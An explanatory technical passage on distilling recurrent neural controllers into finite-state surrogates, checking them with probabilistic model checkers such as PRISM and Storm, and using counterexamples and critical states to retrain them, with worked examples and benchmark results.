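# Distilling neural controllers into models for probabilistic model checking, and repairing them with counterexamples

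## Background: from recorded runs to a checked probability

A neural controller is a neural network that controls a system. At each step it receives an observation, such as a speed and a distance, and returns an action, such as a braking force. Most neural controllers, also called policies, come from reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error using a numerical reward. Probabilistic model checking, a technique from computer science, takes a finite model of a random system and computes the probability of an event, such as a car crashing during a trip, by exhaustive numerical analysis. It then checks whether that probability meets a requirement, such as being at most 0.5%.

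A large network acting in a random environment is not a finite model, so probabilistic model checking does not apply to it directly. One remedy is to fit a small model, called a surrogate, to the behaviour of the controller or of the whole controlled system, and to run the model checker on that instead. If the surrogate violates the requirement, the evidence of the violation can be used to retrain the network.

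### Why not verify the network itself

Even for a single decision, it can be hard to determine whether any allowed input produces an output in a given set. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. A follow-up, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), repairs flaws in earlier proofs that the general problem is NP-complete.

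A requirement about crashes concerns many decisions in a row, with the environment responding after each. Set-propagation tools handle this by computing a region guaranteed to contain every possible output of the network, pushing that region through the equations of motion, and repeating. Each region is a little too large, and the excess compounds. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) adds that these tools depend on accurate, deterministic models of the environment, and that most successes so far are on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Dividing the environment into discrete cells allows richer requirements, but the number of cells also grows very quickly.

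Randomness changes the question from whether the car can crash to how often it does. Memory makes this question even harder to answer, because a recurrent network's action depends on both the current observation and its hidden state, a vector of numbers carried from one step to the next. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proves that measuring exactly how much of the feasible hidden-state space leads to an undesired action is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

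The usual fallback is simulation. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers typically estimate the value of a recurrent policy this way because calculating it exactly is intractable in general. Simulation is a serious alternative to the methods that follow, but at a crash rate of 0.5%, a thousand runs yield about five crashes, which give little guidance on what to fix. A surrogate built from the same runs can use the near misses from all of them to estimate how near misses end.

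### The loop

In its complete form the method is a cycle.

1. Run the controlled system, or a simulator of it, and record traces: sequences of states or observations, with the actions where they are available.
2. Fit a surrogate with finitely many states. Where the surrogate imitates the outputs of the network itself, this step is distillation.
3. Give the surrogate and the requirement to a probabilistic model checker.
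4. If the computed probability breaks the limit, extract a counterexample, meaning the part of the surrogate that carries too much probability.
5. Retrain the network on the situations in the counterexample, then go back to step 1, because the old traces no longer describe the new network.

The cycle stops when the surrogate meets the requirement or when time runs out. The model checker's proofs apply only to the surrogate. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) run a version of the whole cycle and get hard guarantees for the strategy they extract from the network, but they state that these do not directly carry over to the network. Differences between the surrogate and the real system can also produce spurious counterexamples, which are violations that exist only in the surrogate.

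### Chains, decision processes and controllers with memory

A Markov chain has a finite set of states, an initial state, and for each pair of states s and s′ a fixed probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ in one step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. Labels mark the states where facts such as "crashed" hold. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state, not on how the chain reached it. This simplifies calculation but is a strong assumption about a real vehicle.

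A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions: T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′ after action a in state s. An MDP has no single crash probability until someone fixes a controller. Once a controller picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the choice disappears and an ordinary chain remains, the induced Markov chain:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the controller receives only an observation z = O(s), and several states may share the same observation. For example, a lane hidden behind a truck looks the same whether or not there is a car in it. Earlier observations can help the controller tell such states apart, so the best controller may need unlimited memory.

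A finite-state controller makes do with a limited amount. In the definition that Hudák and colleagues use, it has a finite set of memory nodes, a starting node, an action function δ(a | n, z) and a memory update η(n′ | n, z). A driving controller might have two nodes, one for "clear road lately" and one for "braked a moment ago". Running such a controller in a POMDP induces a Markov chain whose states are pairs of an environment state and a memory node:

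T(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a), with z = O(s)

With 10,000 environment states and four nodes, there are at most 40,000 pairs, which a model checker can handle easily. A recurrent network has the same structure, but its memory is a vector of real numbers, so the set of pairs is no longer finite and a model checker cannot enumerate it.

### Stating the requirement

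Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system. An LTL formula combines facts about states using "not", "and", "or" and operators over time. The table also includes "eventually" with a deadline, which is common in probabilistic requirements.

| Operator | Holds on a run if |
|---|---|
| next: ○a, or X a | a holds at the next step |
| eventually: ◇a, or F a | a holds now or at some later step |
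| always: □a, or G a | a holds now and at every later step |
| until: a U b | b holds now or later, and a holds at every step before that |
| bounded eventually: ◇≤h a | a holds within h steps |

Carr and colleagues, for instance, require a robot on a grid to satisfy ¬X U A, which means reaching the goal A without first touching an obstacle X. Temporal operators can also be nested, as in □◇A ∧ □◇B, which requires the robot to keep returning to both A and B forever.

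A probability bound around such a formula turns it into a requirement on the whole system. P≤0.005(◇crash) holds if the runs that end in a crash have a total probability of at most 0.005, and the query P=?(◇crash) returns that probability. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), each temporal operator must be directly under its own P, so a formula is true or false of a state, and one P can appear inside another. LTL allows temporal operators to nest freely under one P.

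The standard tools are PRISM and Storm. For an LTL formula, a checker such as PRISM first combines the model with an automaton that tracks progress through the formula. It then computes a reachability probability, as it does for PCTL, which is the probability of ever entering a given set of target states. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) give the equations in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*. The probability is 1 for a target state and 0 for a state from which no path leads to the target. For any other state s, it is the weighted average over the successors, Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′). This gives one linear equation per state, and Carr and colleagues say the tools can handle billions of states.

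### A worked example

Suppose a neural controller drives a car, and software sorts each moment of the recorded trips into one of four states: cruise, close (to another vehicle), crash and done. From cruise, the car moves to close with probability 0.1 and to done with probability 0.9. The recordings contain 100 visits to close. The car returned to cruise after 80 of them, stayed in close for another step after 15, and crashed after 5. Dividing by 100 gives estimated probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The last estimate is rough because it rests on only five events. Crash and done are final states. The requirement is P≤0.005(◇crash), meaning that the probability of eventually reaching crash must be at most 0.005.

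The surrogate takes a few lines in the PRISM modelling language, which Storm also accepts. Each command gives a condition on the current state, followed by the possible updates and their probabilities.

```
dtmc
module car
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 cruise, 1 close, 2 crash, 3 done
  [] s=0 -> 0.1:(s'=1) + 0.9:(s'=3);
  [] s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.15:(s'=1) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [] s>1 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
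label "crash" = s=2;
```

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses the same language to describe the upkeep of three ageing bridges. That model is an MDP, so the square brackets contain an action name.

Let x be the probability of an eventual crash from cruise and y the probability from close. Then

x = 0.1y

y = 0.8x + 0.15y + 0.05

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = 0.08y + 0.15y + 0.05, so 0.77y = 0.05 and y ≈ 0.065. Then x ≈ 0.0065, so the surrogate exceeds the limit of 0.005 by about 30%.

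### Why one bad run is not a counterexample

A single crash would refute a requirement that the car never crashes, but refuting one that allows crashes up to a certain probability can take several routes to a crash. In the example, the most probable route is cruise, close, crash, with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. This equals the limit, which the requirement permits. The next most probable route is cruise, close, close, crash, with probability 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.00075. The two routes have a combined probability of 0.00575, which exceeds the limit and so proves the violation.

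In *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) define a counterexample as a set of paths into the bad states whose total probability exceeds the bound. They point out that the most probable path alone often has a probability far below the bound. To find a set with as few paths as possible, they give each transition a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, which makes the most probable path the shortest. A standard algorithm then lists paths from shortest to longest until their total probability exceeds the bound.

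The list can become very long. In the example, the car may also return to cruise and come close again any number of times. Each visit to close leads to another with probability 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23, so the crashing paths have a total probability of 0.005 × (1 + 0.23 + 0.23² + …) = 0.005/0.77, the 0.0065 found above. Two paths were enough to show a violation of the 0.005 limit. If the requirement were a probability strictly below 1/154, the exact value of x, no finite set of paths would prove the violation. Han and colleagues found that, in a protocol that computers on a network use to elect a leader, the number of paths in a counterexample can grow doubly exponentially with the protocol's parameters.

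The other common form of counterexample is a set of states. Ábrahám and colleagues define a critical subsystem as a part of the chain that violates the bound even when only the paths that stay inside it are counted. Here cruise, close and crash form a critical subsystem containing infinitely many paths, and no smaller set of states connects the start to a crash. Finding the smallest critical subsystem of a large chain takes a lot of computation, so heuristic methods start from the initial state and add the states along probable paths until the subsystem violates the bound.

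Carr and colleagues use a looser test, in which a state is critical if the probability of violation from that state onward exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the "close" state is critical (0.065) and the "cruise" state is not (0.0065). Critical states can exist even when the system meets its requirement, so they are better as a guide to where the controller needs work than as proof that it fails. Such a guide may be more useful for retraining, because new training runs can start from the critical states. Unlike a path, however, a set of states does not show the order in which things went wrong.

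### What the surrogate replaces

The chain in the car example stands in for both the controller and its environment, so its probabilities combine the network's behavior with the effects of the road and other drivers. Building the chain requires only recordings, not a separate model of the environment. However, the 0.05 probability of moving from "close" to "crash" could come from late braking or from ice, and we can't tell which from the chain.

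When a trusted model of the environment is available, the surrogate can replace just the controller. In Lexpop, Hudák and colleagues train a recurrent network on a known POMDP, extract a finite-state controller that mimics it, and use Storm to analyse the chain that this controller induces in the original POMDP. Any error in the surrogate is therefore an error about the controller's choices. The finite-state controller can also be deployed in place of the network, and the computed probability then applies to the controller actually running, as far as the environment model is right.

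Marzari and Marchesini object that extracting finite models from recurrent policies relies on ways of discretising the hidden state that scale exponentially with its dimension. They are right about the scaling, since three levels for each of 64 hidden units give 3⁶⁴ combinations, about 3 × 10³⁰. Lexpop avoids this problem because it treats the network as a black box and learns from sampled behaviour instead of discretising the hidden state. However, the extracted controller may differ from the network in situations that the samples missed.

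A surrogate can also replace a perception network. Many vehicles combine such a network with a conventional controller, and the network is the harder part to analyze. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Dreossi and others that replaces the perception network with simplified abstractions, searches for controller failures with these in place, and then looks for real perception errors with which to refine the abstractions. The method does not compute the probability of these failures.

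### Repairing a model and repairing a network

Repair had an established meaning in this field before anyone applied it to neural controllers. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) traces the model repair problem to Smolka and colleagues, who posed it in 2011. The problem is to make a Markov chain satisfy a requirement it violates by changing only its transition probabilities. Some versions minimize a cost function over the changes. Češka and colleagues also allow transitions to be added or removed. They speed up the search with critical subsystems, which are fragments that violate the requirement on their own, so any candidate chain containing one can be ruled out.

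In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues repair a model in small steps. They compute the probability of reaching the bad state from every state, pick a state whose probabilities they can adjust, shift some probability from its more dangerous successors to safer ones, and repeat until the requirement holds or no further step helps. In the car example, one step is enough. Among the transitions out of close, moving 0.012 of probability from crash to cruise leaves 0.038 for crash and 0.812 for cruise, and x falls to about 0.0049. Lowering the probability of entering close, from 0.1 to 0.078, would also meet the requirement.

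Neither change makes the car safer. The 0.05 measures how the network and the road behave together, and no parameter in the network corresponds to it. Model repair changes real behaviour only when the designer can set the adjustable probabilities in the real system. In an example from Pathak and colleagues, a robot tries to catch an object that moves at random between two places, and a catch at place 2 is dangerous. The adjustable probabilities are the robot's own chances of staying or moving, which the designer can set. If the robot starts at place 1 and the object at place 2, raising the robot's chance of staying at place 1 from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the probability of a dangerous catch from 1/2 to 1/3.

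Engineers have to change a network's weights to repair it, usually by further training, and the same weights govern its behaviour in both close and cruise. A repaired chain can at best serve as a target for that training. Manganaris and colleagues find that existing repair techniques mostly deal with classifiers, generative models and policies that choose from a short list of actions, and that repairing controllers in complex physical systems needs further work.

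## Retraining a recurrent network from critical states (Carr and colleagues, 2019)

Carr and colleagues (2019) built an early system that covers the whole cycle of distillation, checking and repair. They copy a recurrent network's choices into a small table, check the table with a probabilistic model checker, adjust the entries that cause the check to fail, and retrain the network on behaviour that the adjusted table generates. The repair is possible because a designer can change the probabilities with which a controller picks its actions, unlike probabilities in the environment, such as the chance of ice on a road.

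Before the 2019 paper, *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) used a model checker's counterexamples in apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns from demonstrations. Then Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, had a person steer a simulated agent and turned their choices into a strategy (policy). When the strategy failed its check, the person went back to the critical parts of the simulation and tried again. On a 4×4 grid, three rounds of this raised the probability of reaching the goal without a crash from 0.129 to 0.799, and a fourth round changed nothing. The 2019 method replaces the person with a network.

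Finding the best strategy for a POMDP with no time limit is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. But checking a given finite-memory strategy takes only polynomial time, so it makes sense to have a network propose strategies, with no guarantee that they are good, and then check each one exactly.

### Learning from a controller that sees everything

The method starts from a complete POMDP, including every transition probability. Carr and colleagues first ignore the limits on what the controller can observe and solve the underlying MDP, which is much easier. The resulting strategy meets the requirement as long as it knows the exact state. They run this strategy from starting states drawn uniformly from the whole state space, up to a fixed number of steps, and replace each state in each run with the observation it would produce.

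The resulting sequences of observations and actions are the training set for an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common type of recurrent network. The LSTM learns to output a probability for each possible next action, given everything observed so far. It is trained to imitate a teacher with access to the full state, without trial and error.

Because the network lacks some of the information the teacher had, it learns a mixture of the teacher's choices. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021), which presents a later version of the method, gives an example with three states that all look blue. The teacher starts with "up" in two of three training sequences and with "down" in the other, so the network chooses "up" with probability 0.67 when it first observes blue. Only one sequence continues after blue,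 up, blue, and its next action is "down", so after that history the network chooses "down" with probability 1.

For POMDPs with more than 100,000 states, Carr and colleagues generate the training data in a smaller environment with the same observations and actions. An agent that sees only the cells around it can learn on a 10×10 grid and then act on a 30×30 one.

### Reading a strategy off the network

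The simplest table has one row per observation. The entry σ(z)(a) is the network's predicted probability of choosing action a on observation z. The network can give different outputs for the same observation. Carr and colleagues use the first prediction they get, but mention averaging several as an option.

A table of this kind has no memory, but choosing actions at random can partly compensate for that. In an example from the 2018 paper, always choosing "up" in three states that look alike reaches the goal with probability 2/3. Choosing "up" with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, reaches it with probability 2/3 + p/3, because occasionally choosing "down" succeeds where always choosing "up" would fail. A strategy with memory reaches the goal with certainty.

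When the memoryless table is too weak, Carr and colleagues add memory nodes by hand, with an update rule fixed in advance, such as moving to the next node whenever an observation repeats. They then train the network on observation-node pairs. The table gets one row for each pair, so 256 observations and eight nodes give 2,048 rows. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, point out that memory designed this way does not reflect the network's own memory, which they extract from the network instead.

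The table fixes every choice in the POMDP, so it induces a Markov chain. PRISM checks the chain against LTL requirements, and Storm computes expected costs such as the number of steps to a goal. Both return a value for every state, and the repair step needs all of these values.

### Critical decisions

Carr and colleagues extend the idea of a critical state, one from which a violation is too likely, to the entries of the table. The threshold for "too likely" may differ from state to state. An entry σ(z)(a) > 0 is a critical decision if there are states s and s′ such that

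- s produces the observation z,
- action a can lead from s to s′, so P(s, a, s′) > 0, and
- s′ is critical.

A decision is critical if the action could lead to a critical state from even one of the states that look alike. For a driver behind a truck, overtaking is a critical decision if the hidden lane might contain a car, even if it rarely does. The method uses the set of critical decisions as its counterexample. This set is broad because it includes actions with only a tiny chance of leading to a critical state.

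### Redistributing the probabilities

For each observation z with a critical decision, Carr and colleagues solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. It chooses new probabilities σ(z)(a) for that row of the table:

maximise the smallest p_s over all states s with O(s) = z, where

p_s = Σₐ σ(z)(a) · Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · p\*(s′)

Here p\*(s′) is the probability of success from s′ that the model checker has just computed. The inner sum is the value of taking action a in state s, and the outer sum averages that value over the row. The program should maximise when p\* measures something good, such as reaching the goal safely. The paper defines critical states for an upper limit on something bad, so there the program would have to minimise the largest value instead.

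Suppose two states look alike. From the first, "left" succeeds with probability 0.9 and "right" with 0.3. From the second, "left" succeeds with probability 0.1 and "right" with 0.7. Always going left gives a worst case of 0.1, and always going right gives 0.3. If the controller instead goes left with probability q, its success probabilities from the two states are 0.3 + 0.6q and 0.7 − 0.6q. The worst case is highest when these are equal, at q = 1/3, where both are 0.5.

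The improvement is only local. If the old strategy always went left, the success probability from the first state drops from 0.9 to 0.5, and every state that leads to it becomes worse too. The program does not account for this, because it holds p\* at the old values and treats each observation separately. It also ignores how often each state occurs. If the agent is in the first state 99% of the time, always going left succeeds with probability 0.892, far better than 0.5. Carr and colleagues state that the step gives no guarantee about global behaviour, and in their 2021 paper they describe it as a way to get better training data.

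Carr and colleagues then use the adjusted strategy to generate new runs from the critical states, convert these into observation-action sequences as before, and retrain the network on them. Because the network is retrained only on these examples, it may not reproduce the new probabilities exactly. In the next round, they extract a new table and check it. The loop ends when the requirement holds, when progress falls below a chosen level, or after a set number of rounds.

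### The benchmarks

Carr and colleagues test the method on six families of problems. Three are grids with temporal-logic or delivery tasks, where the agent receives a yes-or-no observation for each of the eight neighbouring cells, giving 256 possible combinations. The other three are standard POMDP problems with far fewer observations. One of these, RockSample, was introduced by Smith and Simmons (2004) in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* as a model of a rover exploring for science.

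| Problem | Task | States | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(c) | Reach a goal on a c×c grid without hitting fixed obstacles or one that moves at random | c⁴ | 256 |
| Delivery(c) | Carry an object from A to B in as few steps as possible | c² | 256 |
| Slippery(c) | Go back and forth between A and B forever without hitting an obstacle, while slipping to either side with probability 0.1 each | c² | 256 |
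| Maze(c) | Leave a maze with c + 2 rows in as few steps as possible, seeing only the adjacent walls | 3c + 8 | 7 |
| Grid(c) | Find the goal from a random cell, recognising only the goal itself | c² | 2 |
| RockSample[n, k] | Collect valuable rocks among k on an n×n map, using a noisy sensor to check them from afar | 257 to 12,545 | 2 |

One of the two comparison tools is PRISM-POMDP, from *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2017). It solves the problem on a finite grid of beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states the agent might be in, and returns a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value. The other is SolvePOMDP, a planning tool that handles expected costs and rewards. Because these tools search for the best value and not just an acceptable one, Carr and colleagues always run their own loop for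 ten iterations, even if a strategy meets the requirement sooner. All runs had 12 GB of memory and at most 100,000 seconds.

### Results

The table gives the probability of reaching the goal safely in Navigation. The state counts are for the model that Carr and colleagues check, which grows with the number of memory nodes.

| Problem | Memory nodes | States | Probability | Time (s) | PRISM-POMDP |
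|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(3) | none | 333 | 0.74 | 14 | 0.84 in 74 s |
| Navigation(4) | none | 1,088 | 0.82 | 23 | 0.93 in 1,035 s |
| Navigation(4) | 2 | 13,373 | 0.91 | 47 | |
| Navigation(4) | 4 | 26,741 | 0.92 | 59 | |
| Navigation(4) | 8 | 53,477 | 0.92 | 85 | |
| Navigation(10) | none | 49,060 | 0.79 | 823 | out of memory |
| Navigation(10) | 4 | 950,101 | 0.85 | 1,489 | |
| Navigation(10) | 8 | 1,900,197 | 0.81 | 1,805 | |
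| Navigation(30) | none | 4,045,840 | 0.95 | 25,191 | out of memory |

On the 4×4 grid, two memory nodes close most of the gap to PRISM-POMDP in under a twentieth of the time. The 0.93 is the worst-case end of a bound, so the true optimum may be higher. More memory does not always help, since eight nodes do worse than four on the 10×10 grid. Carr and colleagues note that larger controllers may need more training data.

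The value of 0.95 on the 30×30 grid shows that the method can produce and check a strategy for about four million states. It is weaker evidence that the strategy is good, because a single moving obstacle is easier to avoid on a large grid and no other tool produced a value for comparison. The method exceeded the time limit on the 40×40 grid.

On a 6×6 grid, Carr and colleagues also tracked the number of critical states over the ten iterations. The number fell as the probability of success rose, which they take as evidence that the local improvement works. But they do not compare their method with retraining on the same amount of data from ordinary starting states, so some of the gain may come simply from more training.

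Results elsewhere are mixed. On Delivery(4), the method averaged 6.02 steps against an optimum of 6.0. On Slippery(4), PRISM-POMDP did better (0.90 against 0.78) and ran faster (5 seconds against 68). With hand-designed memory, the method nearly matched the solvers on Maze(1), taking 4.31 steps against their 4.30, but did much worse on Maze(10). It took 100.21 steps there with eleven nodes, while the automatic extraction of 2020 took 23.02 with five.

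In RockSample, a rover must learn which rocks are valuable, so it should sometimes spend a move checking one. The training data contains no examples of checking, because the all-seeing teacher already knows which rocks are valuable. The linear program is unlikely to correct this, because checking has value only if the current strategy already acts on the reading. On RockSample[7,8], the method earned a reward of 20.32 in 861 seconds, while SolvePOMDP earned 21.64 in 20,458 seconds. The method's score may overstate its performance, because the 2021 paper lists the same figure and explains that its RockSample results required forcing the agent to check the nearest rock from time to time. Without any memory, the best strategy was to collect nothing and drive to the exit for a reward of 10.

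### A known environment and a guarantee for the table

The MDP solution, the induced chain and the linear program all use the POMDP's transition probabilities. The method therefore doesn't include fitting a model of the environment to recorded runs, which would be necessary for a car on a real road because nobody has those probabilities. Hudák and colleagues argue that even when the model is known, using information from it to train recurrent networks, as earlier work on finding controllers did, scales badly and depends on suboptimal approximations. Lexpop instead trains its network by reinforcement learning on simulated runs.

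The guarantee covers only the table, as Carr and colleagues acknowledge. The LSTM's output depends on the whole history, while the table's depends on the current observation and at most a hand-designed node. Two different histories can therefore lead to the same row of the table but to different action probabilities in the network. The 2019 experiments do not measure how often this happens, so a checked probability of 0.92 for the table does not establish the network's probability, which could be better or worse. A critical decision can also be spurious, because the network may retain enough of the history to avoid a mistake that the table makes. Anyone who deploys the table to keep the guarantee uses the network only to find the table.

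## Extracting the network's memory automatically, and choosing between more memory and more training

In the 2019 system, a person designs the controller's memory and the network only supplies the actions. In 2020 Carr and colleagues instead extracted the memory from the trained network, and they extended the method in their 2021 paper. Both papers describe the same system, which still needs a complete POMDP, learns from a teacher that sees the full state, and checks the extracted controller with PRISM or Storm. It adds automatic extraction to the loop, along with a test after each failed check to decide whether to retrain the network or give the surrogate more memory.

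### Rounding the hidden state

To turn a network's real-valued hidden state into a finite list of memory nodes, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, use an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder E, compresses the hidden state h into a short code. Its second half, the decoder D, rebuilds the hidden state from the code. In between, Koul and colleagues round each number in the code to −1, 0 or 1:

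b(h) = D(round(E(h)))

They call this a quantised bottleneck. A bottleneck with B neurons can produce at most 3^B codes, so one neuron allows 3, three allow 27 and eight allow 6,561.

To train the autoencoder, Koul and colleagues run the original network in its environment and collect its hidden states. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would prevent gradient descent from training the encoder, so they compute the gradients as if the rounding step were absent. They also replace the usual tanh function at the end of the encoder, because it is steep around zero and rarely produces values that round to 0. They use 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x) instead, which is flat around zero.

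They then insert the trained autoencoder into the loop that carries the hidden state from one step to the next. If it reproduced every hidden state perfectly, the network would behave exactly as before. But everything the network remembers now passes through the code, so the current code and the next observation together determine the next code. The network has become a finite-state machine. (A second autoencoder does the same for observations such as video frames. Carr and colleagues don't need it, because their POMDPs have finitely many observations.)

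The number of possible codes for a discretised hidden state grows exponentially, as Marzari and Marchesini object, but a network may use very few of them. Koul and colleagues used 64 bottleneck neurons for the video game Pong, and fewer than 400 codes occurred when the network played. A standard procedure for merging equivalent states reduced these to three or four, and the resulting machine still got the network's full score of 21.

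The extracted machines did less well on Breakout. The network scored 773, and the best machine scored 423, even after Koul and colleagues had fine-tuned it to match the network's action probabilities. They traced the loss to rare moments in the game. For example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the machine never pressed it. An autoencoder that minimises its average error can get a rare state wrong, even when much depends on that state. Koul and colleagues had tried to prevent this by adding random actions to the training runs about 30% of the time, but this was not enough. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where the states that matter are often rare.

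### From codes to a controller

Carr and colleagues place the autoencoder directly before the softmax layer, the final layer, which turns the network's output into action probabilities. They run the modified network in the POMDP and record four things at each step: the current code, the action, the next observation and the next code. Each distinct code becomes a memory node. The records then fill a table of memory updates. For a driving controller with two bottleneck neurons, part of it might look like this:

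| Current node | Action | Next observation | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | accelerate | clear road | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | brake | car ahead | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | brake | car ahead | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | brake | clear road | (1, 0) |

Two neurons allow nine codes, but if only these two occur, the controller has two nodes. Nobody chose what the nodes stand for, though a reader might recognise them as "clear road lately" and "braked a moment ago". Carr and colleagues find the action probabilities by querying the softmax layer for every pair of node and observation.

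The position of the autoencoder determines whether a given node and observation always lead to the same next node, as they do in Koul and colleagues' arrangement. If the autoencoder affects only the path to the softmax layer, the network still carries its unrounded hidden state forward and the code only labels that state, so two hidden states with the same code can lead to different nodes after the same observation. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that the same node, action and observation may lead to different nodes. They could have made the memory update random, with probabilities proportional to how often each next node occurs, but they judged that the benefit would not justify the extra sampling and that adding nodes could have the same effect.

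The table can also have gaps, because some combinations of node, action and observation may never come up in the simulated runs. With eight nodes, four actions and 256 observations, it has 8,192 cells. A softmax layer gives every action at least a small probability, so the induced Markov chain may reach combinations that the runs missed, and the model checker needs a next node for each. Carr and colleagues give no rule for filling the empty cells.

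They also do not measure how closely the controller matches the network, though they report that the network agrees with its training data on 84% to 90% of actions. As in 2019, the guarantee covers only the controller. One way to narrow this gap would be to put the autoencoder on the loop, as Koul and colleagues did, and deploy the modified network. The extracted machine would then describe the deployed network exactly, apart from any missing entries in the table.

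Both papers use B_h for the number of bottleneck neurons and also for the number of memory nodes, which can mislead because each extra neuron triples the number of possible nodes. In the results, B_h appears to mean the number of nodes. For RockSample, Carr and colleagues describe the controller with B_h = 1 as having a single node, although one neuron would allow three. For Maze(10), which has 38 states, the 2020 paper lists a memory of 5 and the 2021 paper lists a chain of 190 states, which is 5 × 38.

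### The entropy test

When the controller fails its check, the network may need more training because it has not learned a good enough policy. Alternatively, the network's policy may be good enough, but the controller has too few nodes to reproduce it and needs more memory.

Carr and colleagues start from the counterexample. The model checker gives a success probability for every pair of memory node and environment state, and they collect the pairs whose probability is too low. These pairs are more precise than a list of critical states because they include the memory node. For example, being close behind a truck might be critical if the controller's memory is "clear road lately" but not if it is "braked a moment ago".

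For each critical pair they compute the entropy of the controller's action probabilities, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. If there are k actions and the controller chooses action a with probability α(a), then

H = −Σₐ α(a) · log_k α(a)

Using k as the base of the logarithm keeps H between 0 and 1. With four actions:

| Action probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 |
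| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |

They average H over all critical pairs and compare the result with a threshold (0.5 in their example). An average above the threshold suggests that the network's choice of action is uncertain because it has not seen these situations, so they retrain it on runs that start from the critical pairs, using action probabilities adjusted by the linear program from 2019. An average at or below the threshold suggests that the network's choice is clear but the controller is too coarse, so they raise the limit on memory and extract again without retraining. Once the controller reaches its maximum memory, they retrain regardless of the entropy.

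The 2020 paper is inconsistent about this rule. In the outline of their method, Carr and colleagues add memory when entropy is high and retrain when it is low, and they left this unchanged in the published conference version. The introduction, method section and worked example give the opposite rule. The 2021 paper settles on retraining at high entropy, as does *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey that incorporates both papers.

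### Can entropy tell the two causes apart?

Better training can probably improve some controllers without adding memory. In Maze(1), the extracted controller has two nodes, which is enough for an optimal controller. It needs 4.33 steps on average instead of the optimal 4.30 because it still randomises in two places where the optimal controller always takes the same action.

But a network can be uncertain because it has learned its data correctly. In the earlier example with three blue states, the network correctly learns to start with "up" with probability 0.67. With two actions, these probabilities give an entropy of 0.92, so the test would lead to retraining if the state were critical. The network would learn the same probabilities from more runs with the same proportions.

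A good controller may also randomise to make up for missing memory. In the earlier example with "left" and "right", the 2019 linear program of Carr and colleagues chooses left with probability 1/3. A network that learned this perfectly would also have an entropy of 0.92, which would count as a sign of too little training under the test, even though the repair had succeeded.

A third problem is that a coarse controller can itself cause high entropy. Suppose the network always goes left after one history and always goes right after another, but the bottleneck gives both histories the same code. The decoder then produces one hidden state for both, and the softmax layer may output a mixture of left and right, even though the original network's choice after each history is deterministic. The correct remedy is more memory, as in the reversed rule of the 2020 outline.

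Carr and colleagues' own experiment suggests that this happens. They switched off the test, fixed B_h at 1, 2 or 3, and kept adding training data. On Navigation(5), entropy fell as the data grew from about 1,000 samples to 100,000. More memory lowered entropy when there was plenty of data, which they attribute to a closer match with the network, but raised it when there was little. So entropy depends on both the amount of training and the amount of memory.

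Low entropy is hard to interpret too, since a network can be confidently wrong. If the teacher never takes an action, such as checking rocks in RockSample, the network may learn to rule it out with high confidence, and adding memory will not introduce it. Averaging is also a problem because it gives every critical pair the same weight, whether the system visits it in half of all runs or almost never.

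A more direct test would be to take the histories that led to each critical pair from the simulated runs, feed them to the original network, and check its outputs. If the network clearly favors one action after each history but the controller does not, the controller is too coarse. If the network does not clearly favor an action either, more memory alone will not help, and the remaining question is whether this randomness is intended. Carr and colleagues do not try this, nor do they compare their test with a simple rule such as alternating between more memory and more training.

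A wrong diagnosis mainly wastes a round. The result is still sound, because the model checker computes the exact probability for whatever controller the round produces.

### Building the requirement into the state

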